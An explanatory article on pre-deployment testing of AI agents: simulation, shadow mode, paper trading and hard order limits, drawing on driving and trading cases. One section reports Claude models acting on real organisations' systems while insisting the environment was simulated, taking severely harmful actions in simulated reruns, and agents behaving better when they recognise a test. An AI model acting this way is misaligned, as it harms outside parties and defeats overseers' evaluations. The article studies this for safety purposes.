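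Henning and colleagues compared markets of human traders with markets of language models. The average price across 19 human markets was typically about 21 units from the true value, compared with about 0.7 in markets made up of 20 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Three of the six models tested, GPT-3.5, Grok-2 and Mistral Large, produced patterns closer to human ones, but even GPT-3.5, the model furthest from the true value, was only about 5 units away. When the researchers mixed all six models, one market in three had a noticeable bubble, with a lower peak than in human markets. They conclude that markets of language models should not stand in for human ones.

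In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a US Federal Reserve study, Hansen and Lee (2025) found a similar difference in herding, where investors ignore their own information and follow the crowd. They gave four language models an experiment that 32 finance professionals had done earlier, in which each trader receives a private clue about an asset's value and can see what others have done. The models acted on their own clue in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the set-up, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. They let other people's trades override the clue in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals, and when the models did this, they went against the crowd.

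The models were not simply more logical than people. The experiment normally uses neutral colours for the clues, but when Hansen and Lee made red the sign of a valuable asset and green the sign of a poor one, the models made very few rational decisions. Hansen and Lee also stress that they were not trying to model a realistic market. Both experiments used models that are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

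The same regularity appears outside finance. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared models' and human readers' choices on a reading task with no correct answer, and the models agreed with each other several times more than with the readers. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites research in which models' answers to creativity tests were much more alike than people's.

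Simulation can give a deployer false confidence. A trading agent tested only against sensible traders has never had to handle a panic, and a phone agent may never have dealt with a caller who contradicts himself and then bursts into tears. It would help to add recordings of real people, deliberately awkward scenarios and human testers who are free to improvise. Using several different models as callers may add less variety than it seems to.

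### Traders that make the same mistake

Markets may also change as more of the real traders are language models. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, asked seven models to trade in 64 scenarios. They removed the part of each trade that the gap between price and true value explained, and measured how similar the remainders were. If each remainder has variance σ² and the average correlation between them is ρ, then the average remainder of N traders has variance

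(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as more traders join, because independent mistakes cancel out. The second doesn't depend on N, so shared mistakes remain however many traders there are. In this experiment, the second term came to about half the variance of a single model.

More capable models had more similar remainders, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. This finding is based on 21 pairs drawn from seven models, so each model appears in several pairs. If the finding holds up, buying trading agents from several suppliers would give less protection than expected.

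The researchers then ran simulated markets for a single asset. When the information was accurate, adding language models brought the price closer to the true value. But when every model received eight comments per round claiming that the asset was worth 25% to 30% less than it appeared, the pricing error reached five to seven times that of a market of random traders. The comments also told the models to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measures how readily the models follow bad advice.

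This is compatible with the Federal Reserve study. Traders who trust their own information won't copy a crowd, but they will all still be wrong if they receive the same false information.

How news is presented can change which agents trade. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) filled a market with agents from three model families and varied only how a company's announcement was presented. When a layoff announcement came with explanatory text, agents built on Mistral's model traded at 75% of opportunities instead of 14%. A rehearsal that presents each piece of news only one way could miss such a change.

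A trading agent can pass every test when run alone and still add to a market-wide problem. Its deployer can at least test for this by running it alongside many copies of itself and feeding them all the same false report.

### Events that nobody included

A simulator tests only what its builders put in or what its training data lead it to generate. Kusano and colleagues checked Waymo's scenario library against 419 simulated collisions, based on moments when a test driver had taken over from the software. The library did not cover 106 of them, about a quarter, even though Waymo had been testing on roads for years. In 46 of the missing cases, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in an unexpected way, which is an ordinary event on a city street. Waymo added scenarios to cover them, but a firm new to its task should expect larger gaps.

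Generative simulators widen the range of tests by producing scenes that nobody has recorded. Waymo (2026) describes a world model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that generates camera images and matching data from lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Its examples include a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant. Waymo gives no figure for how closely the results match real driving, and there is little real driving to compare the strangest scenes with.

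Serious failures may also be too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size. If an agent completes n independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. A phone agent that gets through 3,000 simulated calls without a dangerous answer might still give one in every 1,000 calls, or ten a day if it takes 10,000 calls a day. The calculation also assumes that the simulated calls are a fair sample of real ones, which they rarely are. Testing is even harder for driving, where Lambertenghi and colleagues note that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres on the road to show that a car's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers.

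### Mistaking a test for reality, and reality for a test

An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, in which case its score gives false confidence. An agent can also mistake real systems for a simulation, and this has already affected outside organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to such organisations' systems during security exercises. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

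One model eventually realised that its surroundings were real and stopped. Another recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that everything was simulated, despite considerable evidence otherwise. Anthropic reran parts of that case with stronger signs that the systems were real, and the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had first said that the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation, but later judged that it had relied too heavily on their own statements.

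Anthropic then built simulated versions of the situation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was fake. They were right, so the experiment can't show what they would have done in a real environment. Anthropic suggests that training in artificial environments may make models too ready to conclude that they are in one.

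A deployer should make the rehearsal physically unable to reach real customers, markets or machines, whatever the agent's instructions say. Those instructions should be the ones the agent will have in live use, with no hint that mistakes don't count. The deployer can also run some scenarios twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with as few as possible. A large difference between the two results would mean the score can't be trusted. A small difference is weaker evidence that it can be, since the agent may have recognised both runs as tests.

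### What a pass permits

Failures in simulation are often more informative than passes. If the agent promises refunds to impatient callers, the deployer can try to reproduce the problem safely and then fix it or add a limit. A pass is a reason to prefer one version of an agent over another, provided the simulator has ranked similar agents correctly before. It also justifies moving on to tests with live inputs.

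Passing in simulation doesn't show how often the agent will cause harm in real use, and the result applies only to the conditions simulated. If a phone agent passed with English-speaking callers and orders under $100, that result doesn't cover other callers or larger orders. The result also stops applying when the deployer changes the model, its instructions or its tools. Waymo keeps a fixed set of scenarios partly so that it can test each new version of its software and compare it with the last.

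According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo does not consider simulation alone or driving alone enough to decide that its software is ready. The shop with the refund agent has far less experience with simulation than Waymo. If its agent does well with simulated callers, the shop can let it listen to real calls while an employee answers them.

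## Running the agent in shadow mode

In shadow mode, the shop's agent listens to real calls, but callers never hear it. An employee answers the phone as usual. Whenever it is the employee's turn to speak, the agent receives the conversation so far and produces the reply it would have given, along with any function call it would have made. The software stores the reply without playing it. The agent can still look up the caller's order, because that changes nothing, but the software logs any refund request instead of sending it to the payment system. The agent then receives what the employee actually said, and the process repeats at the next turn.

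The callers are real, unlike those in a simulation, and the agent's mistakes don't harm them. The employee shouldn't see the agent's replies during the call, since an employee who copies them will make the agent look more accurate than it is. As in a simulation, the block on real actions should be outside the agent. For example, the agent could use an account that can read records but not change them.

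### What to record

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| The exact input and the time the agent received it | Someone can rerun the decision and check what the agent knew |
| The version of the model, instructions and tools | The result applies only to that version |
| The whole intended action, including doing nothing | Failing to act can also be a mistake |
| The time at which the intended action was ready | A good reply that takes six seconds is a bad reply on the phone |
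| What the employee did, and when | This is the comparison |
| What happened later, such as a complaint or a price change | It sometimes shows who was right |
| Any limit that would have blocked the action | The deployer can test the limits along with the agent |

The time of each input matters most when a firm replays old recordings instead of listening live, because the agent may see information that wasn't yet available at that point in the call. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) shows this error in a test of a simple stock-trading rule, which was to buy shares after good earnings news and bet against them after bad news. The rule appeared to earn 0.32% per trade when the test matched each headline to that day's closing price, but many of the headlines had come out after the close. When the test revealed each headline only after publication, the rule lost 0.07% per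 trade. A replayed phone call would have the same problem if the agent could read a note that the employee added to the customer's account after the call, because the note would show how the call ended.

### When the agent and the employee disagree

When the agent and the employee choose differently, either may be wrong, or both choices may be acceptable. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of driving research, notes that comparisons with a recorded driver often penalise valid alternatives. A car that takes a different lane from the human driver's can still arrive safely.

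To judge disagreements fairly, the shop can show a reviewer both replies in random order, without revealing which is the agent's. The reviewer checks each reply against the refund policy and the customer's records, and grades how much harm a wrong reply could have done. Some disagreements will remain undecided, and the reviewer often can't settle them from what happened later, because that followed from what the employee did. If the employee refused a refund and the caller hung up, nobody knows how the call would have gone with the agent.

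The reviewer also needs to see some of the turns in which the agent and the employee agreed. Suppose that they disagree in 100 of 1,000 turns. The reviewer finds both replies acceptable in 60 of these, only the employee's in 25 and only the agent's in 15. The reviewer then checks 100 of the 900 agreements and finds that both were wrong in two, which suggests about 18 shared mistakes among the 900. The agent's error rate is therefore about 4.3% and the employee's about 3.3%. Using the 10% disagreement rate as the agent's error rate would greatly overstate it, while counting only the 25 turns in which the employee's reply alone was acceptable would understate it, at 2.5%.

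*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the second version of NAVSIM, a widely used driving benchmark, doesn't penalise a model for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke. This is sensible when the human crossed a line to get round a parked van. But a shop that scored its agent this way would miss cases where the agent and its employees both promise refunds after the deadline.

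### Shadow mode in cars

Tesla is the best-known user of shadow mode in vehicles. In October 2016, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that new cars would run the company's driving software in the background to collect evidence of accidents it would have caused or prevented. At an investor event in April 2019, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described how the company had trained a neural network to predict when a car in the next lane was about to cut in. Tesla first sent the network to customers' cars in shadow mode, collected cases in which the prediction was wrong, and retrained the network on them. It let the network affect how the cars drove only after several rounds of this process.

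These statements document the method and its use on one part of the software. They don't include error rates or a comparison with later crashes, so they don't support the claim that shadow mode has shown the whole system drives more safely than people.

Karpathy's example also suits shadow mode unusually well. Observers can see whether the other car cuts in, so nobody has to decide whether the human driver was right. The other car would probably have done the same whether a person or the software was driving the Tesla. Shadow mode is less informative about the agent's own choices, because those choices change what happens next.

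### Small errors that grow

The central weakness of shadow mode is that it is open loop, meaning the agent's actions don't affect what happens next. Suppose the agent would have asked the caller a confusing question. The employee asks a clear one instead, the caller answers it, and the agent starts its next turn in a conversation that is going well. The log shows one poor question in an otherwise good call. In live use, the agent would have to deal with a confused caller, and it may be bad at that. The driving benchmark *NuPlan* (2021) has a similar open-loop test, which scores the path the software plans at each moment but never uses that path to control the vehicle.

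Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how much this can matter for a program that learns by imitating an expert. Suppose the program makes a mistake with probability e at each step, in the situations the expert gets into. If the task has T steps and a bad step costs at most 1, the program may cost more than the expert by up to

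T²e.

The chance of at least one mistake during the task is no more than Te. After that mistake, the program may be in situations it has never seen, and it can get all the remaining steps wrong, up to T of them. Multiplying the two gives the bound, which Ross and Bagnell had proved in an earlier paper. In some tasks the number of mistakes does grow with the square of T.

The bound is much lower if the program has an error rate of e in the situations it reaches itself. To achieve this, developers can use a method called DAgger. They let the program act, have the expert label what the right action would have been in each situation it reached, add these examples to the training data and repeat. The extra cost is then at most

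uTe,

where u is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a wrong step adds no more than 1, the bound is simply Te.

With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, the first bound is 100² × 0.001 = 10 and the second is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. An agent that scores 99.9% could therefore take at most ten bad steps per task, or at most one in every ten tasks on average, depending on the situations in which developers measured the score. Shadow mode measures it in situations a human has created, so only the first, weaker bound applies.

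Both numbers are upper limits, not forecasts. If one mistake ruined every later step, the expected number of bad steps would be about 4.9. If callers usually corrected the agent ("no, the other kettle"), it would be much closer to 0.1. The value of u depends on how easily someone can recover from a mistake. In the worst case, u is as large as T and DAgger loses its advantage. A deployer should therefore trust a good shadow score more for short tasks with people who correct the agent's mistakes than for long tasks in which errors are permanent.

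### What the driving studies found

Researchers have tested this weakness most thoroughly in driving, mainly by comparing scores on recorded drives with results in simulators. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models to steer through a simulated town. Among the better half, average steering error on recorded drives correlated at only 0.39 in magnitude with the share of trips completed in a town and weather the models had not seen before. Two models had similar average errors on the recordings, but one completed most of its trips while the other crashed on every one, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction, a brief mistake that its average error did not reveal.

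*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) found that scores for predicting a human driver's path and scores for driving can move in opposite directions. A set of driving rules more than twenty years old scored 38 out of 100 for prediction and 77 for driving in a simulator where other cars reacted. A small neural network scored 86 for prediction but only 54 for driving. In one scenario, the rules chose a different lane from the human's and stayed on the road, while the network chose the human's lane but drove off the road as its small errors compounded.

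A later paper, *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025), repeated the comparison with 82 models, longer routes and more complicated traffic. Two measures that had done best in the 2018 study had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with driving quality. Part of the reason is that recorded driving is mostly uneventful, so an average reveals little about rare dangerous moments. Giving more weight to errors made when the model was uncertain raised the correlation to 0.69. The study measured uncertainty by running the model several times with parts of the network switched off at random. It also tested the method outside simulation, but only on small robotic and remote-controlled vehicles.

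It also matters what the score measures. Wang, Jiang and colleagues compared published results and found that distance from the human's path did not reliably predict driving performance. NAVSIM's combined score for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress predicted it much better. Across eight models, its rank correlation with results in a reactive simulator was 0.90. The largest exception, SafeDrive, had the best results on every safety measure but came fifth in the simulator, where it lost points for driving too slowly. The paper also cites a Waymo study in which open-loop errors and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular way as models of the same design got larger, but this pattern did not hold across different designs.

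*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, November 2026) shows that models with good NAVSIM scores can still fail to make turns at junctions. Four leading models planned the turn correctly in 86% to 95% of cases when they started from a position the human driver had reached. When the same models had to drive in simulators built from real recordings, they passed only 9% to 68% of turns, even though the rule for passing was more lenient. Most failures had nothing to do with traffic. Rotating the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to the junction, in the direction to which each model was sensitive, made the models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed.

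Gao and colleagues also trained a simple lane-keeping model to turn. In one simulator, it passed 19% of turns at first, 51% after training on recorded drives, and 76% after further training there with DAgger. Leaving out the examples from situations the model had reached itself lowered the pass rate by 9 points in that simulator, and by 14 and 15 points in two others. These examples explain only part of the improvement. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) reports a smaller gain, 5.3 points of driving score, from correcting another model in situations it had reached itself. That model had encountered more near-collisions when driving than in training.

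### Getting more from a shadow run

*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), another survey, concludes that open-loop scores are auxiliary indicators, not final evidence. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends combining at least one test on real recordings with one in which the surroundings react. A deployer can do the same with a shadow log. When the agent would have done something seriously different from the employee, a simulated caller can replace the real one from that moment and continue the call with the agent, much as Waymo simulates what would have happened if a test driver had not intervened.

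The deployer can also put the agent into situations that the employee would never have created. In the 2018 steering study, Codevilla and colleagues added images from cameras pointing 30 degrees to each side, and the correlation with driving success rose from 0.39 to 0.77. For the phone agent, the deployer could edit a real transcript so that the agent appears to have told the caller the wrong deadline, then check whether the agent corrects the mistake in its next reply.

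Another easy test is to run each recorded turn several times and send the turns with the most varied replies to the reviewer first. This borrows the idea of weighting errors by uncertainty, which may work less well in conversation than in driving. The test won't catch a mistake that the agent makes every time.

Even with these additions, a shadow score, like a simulator score, is better for comparing versions of an agent than for predicting how often one will cause harm. The number of clean calls that would justify letting the agent speak depends on how much freedom it would get.

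### Paper trading

Financial firms call their version of shadow mode paper trading. The agent receives live prices and sends orders to a simulated account. It faces more of the consequences of its actions than it would by listening to someone else's phone calls, because a bad purchase stays in the account and the agent has to deal with it. But its orders never affect market prices. In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) ran 21 language models this way for 50 days and assumed that the models' trades were too small to affect prices. That assumption is reasonable for a small order in Nvidia shares, but it would be wrong for a fund selling a large holding in a company whose shares rarely trade, because each sale would lower the price of the next.

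The main alternative to paper trading is a backtest, which runs the agent on past prices. A language model may have learned those prices in training. Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved during periods in 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. Paper trading avoids this problem because it uses new prices, which can't have been in the model's training data.

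The disadvantage of shadow mode is that each day happens only once, so a deployer who changes the agent in the third week can't rerun the first two. A few weeks of results also depend a lot on luck. In Wang's backtests, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models in the 2026 period were only 8.7 points apart.

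### From backtest to real money

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, tested AI trading methods in a backtest, then in paper trading, and then in live trading with real money. They started with 32 methods. Twenty-four were conventional machine-learning models that predict prices, and the other eight learned by trial and error or used language models. Each method either traded one of ten large cryptocurrencies on the exchange OKX or could choose among all ten.

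In a backtest on 2025 prices, 23 of the 24 conventional models made money and none of the other eight did. Fourteen methods went on to paper trading from 4 June to 21 September 2026, and the pattern nearly reversed. Only two of the eight remaining conventional models made money, while all six other methods did. The change of market and a change in position size could both have contributed, since two of the language models had traded with positions of up to ten times their stake in the backtest but only twice their stake on paper.

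To separate the effect of the market from the effect of the testing method, the researchers also ran a backtest on the same months as the paper trading. The returns from the two tests still differed by an average of 6.25 percentage points. Ten of the 14 methods did better in paper trading than in the backtest.

Four methods then traded with real money from 24 August to 21 September. The table shows their returns over those four weeks in all three kinds of test. LSTM, TRA and XGBoost are conventional prediction models, and Qwen is a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

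| Method | Backtest | Paper trading | Real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −2.25% | −0.48% | −0.33% |
| TRA | −9.21% | −10.82% | −14.74% |
| XGBoost | −3.60% | 0.34% | −0.79% |
| Qwen | 6.18% | 10.10% | 3.72% |

Buying Bitcoin and holding it would have returned 11.63%. All four methods also had negative alpha in live trading. Alpha is the part of a return that the market's movement, here the price of Bitcoin, doesn't explain.

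Paper trading predicted live alpha much better than the backtest did, with an average error of 28.51 points compared with 58.85. Errors this large over four weeks presumably mean that the alpha figures are annualised. Paper trading reduced the average error for returns by only about 9%, from 3.18 to 2.90 points. A deployer who mainly wants to know how much money the agent will make or lose would have gained little from it.

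These averages come from four methods, and TRA alone accounts for about three-fifths of the improvement in alpha. For Qwen, the only language model of the four, paper trading predicted real results less accurately than the backtest did on both measures. Paper trading showed a gain of 10.10%, but the real gain was 3.72%. Chance could explain some of this, since four weeks is a short test. Yu and colleagues had also chosen these methods for their good results on paper, so real results were likely to be somewhat worse.

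The study also found that, for these four methods, the average delay between decision and trade rose only from about 39 seconds on paper to 47 seconds live, while the average difference between the intended and actual price rose about sixfold, from 0.31 to 1.86. Some increase is unsurprising, because a paper account fills orders by a rule, whereas a real order needs someone to take the other side. But the increase may not explain the gap in returns. Among the 14 methods in the earlier comparison, those with larger delays or price differences did not have noticeably larger gaps between backtest and paper trading.

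The size of the price difference is also unclear, because the paper's text gives it in percent and its table of live results gives it per mille, or tenths of a percent. On a $1,000 order, an average difference of 1.86 would be $18.60 if the unit is percent and $1.86 if it is per mille. If the difference went against the trader, a strategy expected to earn $5 per order would lose money in the first case and still make money in the second. A deployer can find out which figure is closer for their own agent only by placing some real orders and recording the intended and actual price of each.

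## Hard limits on orders and spending

A deployer learns things from real orders that paper trading can't show, but real orders can also lose money. The deployer therefore sets hard limits before the agent places its first real order. Trading has the longest record of such limits. Firms used them on automated orders well before language-model agents existed, and regulators have reconstructed in detail what happened when a limit was missing.

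### The five pre-trade controls

A pre-trade control is an automatic check on an order before it leaves the firm. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to apply five of these controls to each share or other instrument they trade. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, explains how firms should use them in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). A firm may leave out a control that makes no sense for its strategy if it justifies the decision in its annual self-assessment.

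Suppose a firm's agent normally buys up to 200 shares at about $50 each, so its orders are worth $10,000 at most. The firm might set these limits:

| Control | What it restricts | Limit for this agent |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | How far an order's price may be from the market price | 3% |
| Maximum order value | The money in one order | $20,000 |
| Maximum order volume | The number of shares in one order | 400 |
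| Message limit | How many messages, such as orders and cancellations, the agent may send in a given time | 10 a minute |
| Repeated-execution throttle | How many times a strategy may run automatically | 20 a day |

The agent needs both value and volume limits because each blocks some orders that the other allows. If a faulty data feed gives the share price as $0.50, the value limit alone would allow an order for 40,000 shares that would actually cost $2 million, but the volume limit blocks it. If the agent orders 400 shares at $5,000 each, the value limit blocks the purchase, which the volume limit would allow.

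With these limits, the firm can calculate its exposure without guessing how fast a supervisor would react. If each run of the strategy places one order, the agent can buy at most 20 × $20,000 = $400,000 of shares a day. The collar limits overpayment to about 3% of that, or $12,000. The shares may still fall after the agent buys them, but the firm can't lose more than it paid.

ESMA expects firms to check every order, whatever its size, and not to rely only on the exchange's limits. A firm can't escape the rules by having a trader approve each order, because a computer has still chosen its price, size or timing. Some firms now use generative AI to produce trading signals, and conventional software then acts on them, often with no human involved. ESMA wants these firms to consider the risks of such signals when they set their limits.

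### Hard blocks and soft blocks

Financial regulators call hard and soft limits on orders "hard blocks" and "soft blocks". A soft block has a lower threshold and warns the trader, who may override it. Firms must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft ones too.

A block doesn't count as hard if a trader or trading desk can lift it, even with someone else's consent. Traders also may not get around a hard block by splitting the order. ESMA wants firms to write hard blocks into the trading program's code where possible. For a language-model agent, the natural place for them is the software that forwards its orders to the market. Nothing enforces a limit written only in the agent's instructions, and the agent may misread or forget it.

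ESMA recommends that overriding a soft block should take some effort, such as retyping the order's details. But if only an AI agent receives the warning, it may simply supply whatever confirmation the system requires. It is safer to send the warning to a person and hold the order until they answer, which gives unusually large orders a draft stage.

### Limits on the whole order and its slices

Traders often split a large order (the parent) into many small ones (the children) to avoid moving the price. A limit on each child does little to control the total. Suppose an agent has to buy $1 million of shares in 100 child orders of $10,000, and each child is limited to $20,000. If a fault keeps the agent from stopping at 100, it will have bought $5 million after 500 orders, all of them within the limit. ESMA therefore expects firms to limit the parent as well as the children and to check the children's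 running total against the parent.

Splitting an order can also defeat a limit set by someone else. *Final Notice* (2024), a penalty decision by the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and large investment firms, describes such a case at Citigroup in May 2018. A client wanted to move 3.5 million shares to Citigroup from another bank, so Citigroup had to buy and sell that number at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded the exchange's limit of €20 million. Staff saw that the purchase had failed, split it in two and got the first part into the closing auction, with no limit on the price. They didn't notice until after the auction that the sale had also failed. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

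The exchange's limit had worked, but the staff who split the order didn't know it belonged with another order. An agent that responds to a rejection by trying smaller orders could do the same. The deployer can have the software treat any retry as part of the original order.

### Changing and testing a limit

According to ESMA, a firm's trading, risk management and compliance staff should set hard blocks together, and traders can't change them without a thorough review that involves the other two groups. The firm should base each limit on data, write down its reasons and count how often the limit is triggered.

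For a new agent, a shadow run can supply the data. If the agent intended 10,000 orders and all but ten were below $15,000, a soft block at $15,000 would produce about one warning per thousand orders. If the largest order was for $18,000, a hard block at $20,000 would not have stopped any of them. When a limit never triggers in live use, the agent may be behaving well or the limit may be broken. Placing a deliberately excessive order in a test system will show whether the limit works.

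Firms must test their controls before using them, after a major change to the program that applies them, and after any incident or market change that casts doubt on them. They must also retest the trading algorithm after a material change. ESMA's examples include moving to a new market, replacing a data supplier, changing a risk threshold and retraining a machine-learning component. It warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A deployer who rewords an agent's instructions every week runs the same risk.

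### What the FCA found at ten firms

*Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, covered ten firms that trade by algorithm. All had adequate pre-trade controls, and most adjusted them to the type of algorithm and asset. Many applied the checks on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm.

The weaknesses were mostly in the people and procedures around the limits. Some firms had not made clear who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff did not understand well how they worked. Some firms' simulations were unsophisticated or seemed to cover too few market conditions. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA's reply to a freedom of information request, adds that the FCA required attestations, or formal assurances of progress, from two of the firms.

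The FCA worked from self-assessments, other documents, data requests and meetings, and did not publish a count of the bad orders that limits had stopped. The review is so better evidence that firms have limits than of how well the limits work. Regulators' investigations of failures give much more detail about how well limits work, but they are a biased sample because they leave out the orders that limits blocked.

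### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order form had one field for the value of the basket and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth nearly $7,700, so the basket came to about $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives a minute-by-minute account of what followed.

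The trader checked a field that should have shown the basket's value. A data feed was down, so the software multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected that number and so continued.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks and the rest were soft. One soft block applied to any basket worth more than $100 million, but its warning gave no amount because of the missing data. The trader overrode all the soft warnings with one click. A final box showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

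| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader enters the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stop some orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The algorithmic trading system rejects others | 7 | $7 billion |
| The rest go to the algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Automatic controls suspend most of these after selling begins | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders still running when the trader cancels | 42 | $24.6 billion |
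| Shares sold by then, from almost all of the 284 orders | 283 | $1.4 billion |

Citigroup's systems blocked $255 billion before the selling began and sent $189 billion to the algorithm, which was designed to spread the sales over the day. The selling started at 08:56:40, and within five minutes an index of European shares outside Britain had fallen just over 4%. The trader noticed a strange position in a risk report at 09:07 and cancelled the order at 09:10:30, after several attempts. By then Citigroup had sold shares in 13 countries. It lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of about £62 million.

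The sales averaged about $100 million a minute, so they passed the intended $58 million after roughly 35 seconds. The trader took more than ten minutes to detect the mistake and another three and a half to stop it. Even if the trader had stopped the sales as soon as the mistake was detected, at 09:07, about $1 billion would already have been sold, assuming a steady rate.

A hard limit on the whole basket would have prevented all of them. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the London desk had none. In 2022 the New York limit was $4 billion, about 69 times the $58 million the trader needed. Even a limit that loose would have blocked the mistaken basket, which was 111 times the limit.

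London did have a hard limit of $2 billion per stock, but across 349 stocks this allowed a basket of up to $698 billion, more than the mistaken one. Citigroup later cut the limit to $250 million per stock. That alone would still allow a basket of about $87 billion, so Citigroup also added the $4 billion limit on the whole basket.

The FCA identifies another missing limit that would have stopped every order. Citigroup blocked orders larger than 95% of a stock's average daily trading volume if they went straight to the market, but not if they went through the algorithm. Another control, which suspended trading in a stock if its price had moved by 15% since the order arrived, was too loose. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since. An end date on the increase would have forced a review.

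Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time. The PRA says that following trades through all of them could have exposed the gaps. A deployer can test an agent this way by entering an absurd order in a test copy of the whole system and checking where the order stops. The test is worth repeating with the price feed switched off, because a limit should block any order whose value it can't calculate.

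### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital's software sent millions of small orders, unlike Citigroup's trader, who entered one enormous basket. Knight was an American trading firm that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the failure to one server.

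Knight had updated the software that split parent orders into child orders and sent them to the market. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and no one checked. The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software used a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so the first orders for the new service turned it back on. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight had moved that counter to another part of the software without retesting Power Peg.

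From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

The old function, Power Peg, kept sending child orders for 212 small customer orders, received before the opening, even after they were complete. While staff searched for the cause, they removed the new code from the seven correct servers, which activated Power Peg there too. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up holding $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

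A limit on the size of each order would have been useless here because the 4 million trades covered 397 million shares, an average of about 100 shares per trade. Knight had a limit on prices, but it didn't apply to these orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

A check on the running total would have stopped each parent order once its child orders had filled it. A throttle would also have helped. The old function made an average of nearly 19,000 trades per customer order. A limit of 1,000 per order would have kept the total to at most 212,000 trades, about 5% of the actual number.

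Knight had already set a suitable limit, $2 million, on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to the software that sent orders. Staff could see the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't display the limit. In 45 minutes, Knight built up $6.65 billion of positions, counting both the shares it owned and those it owed. At that average rate, about $2.5 million a second, a connected limit would have stopped the orders in under a second. If losses had stayed in proportion to positions, Knight would have lost about $140,000.

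That estimate is rough. Orders already on their way would have added to the loss, and the account also held positions from other sources, so a workable limit might have had to be higher. But the account would still have reached a $20 million limit in only about eight seconds.

Knight checked orders for errors before they reached the faulty software, but it had no adequate checks on the orders that came out. The last check has to come after the last program that can create or change an order. For an AI agent, this means checking the order sent to the exchange, because even a sensible plan may lead to a bad order.

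### Robinhood's separate accounts for agents

Private investors can now let AI agents trade for them too. In May 2026, the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own agents to a separate account. According to Robinhood (2026), the agent can use only the money the customer deposits there. The customer gets a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap. Robinhood also offered a virtual credit card for agents, with a spending limit that only the customer can change.

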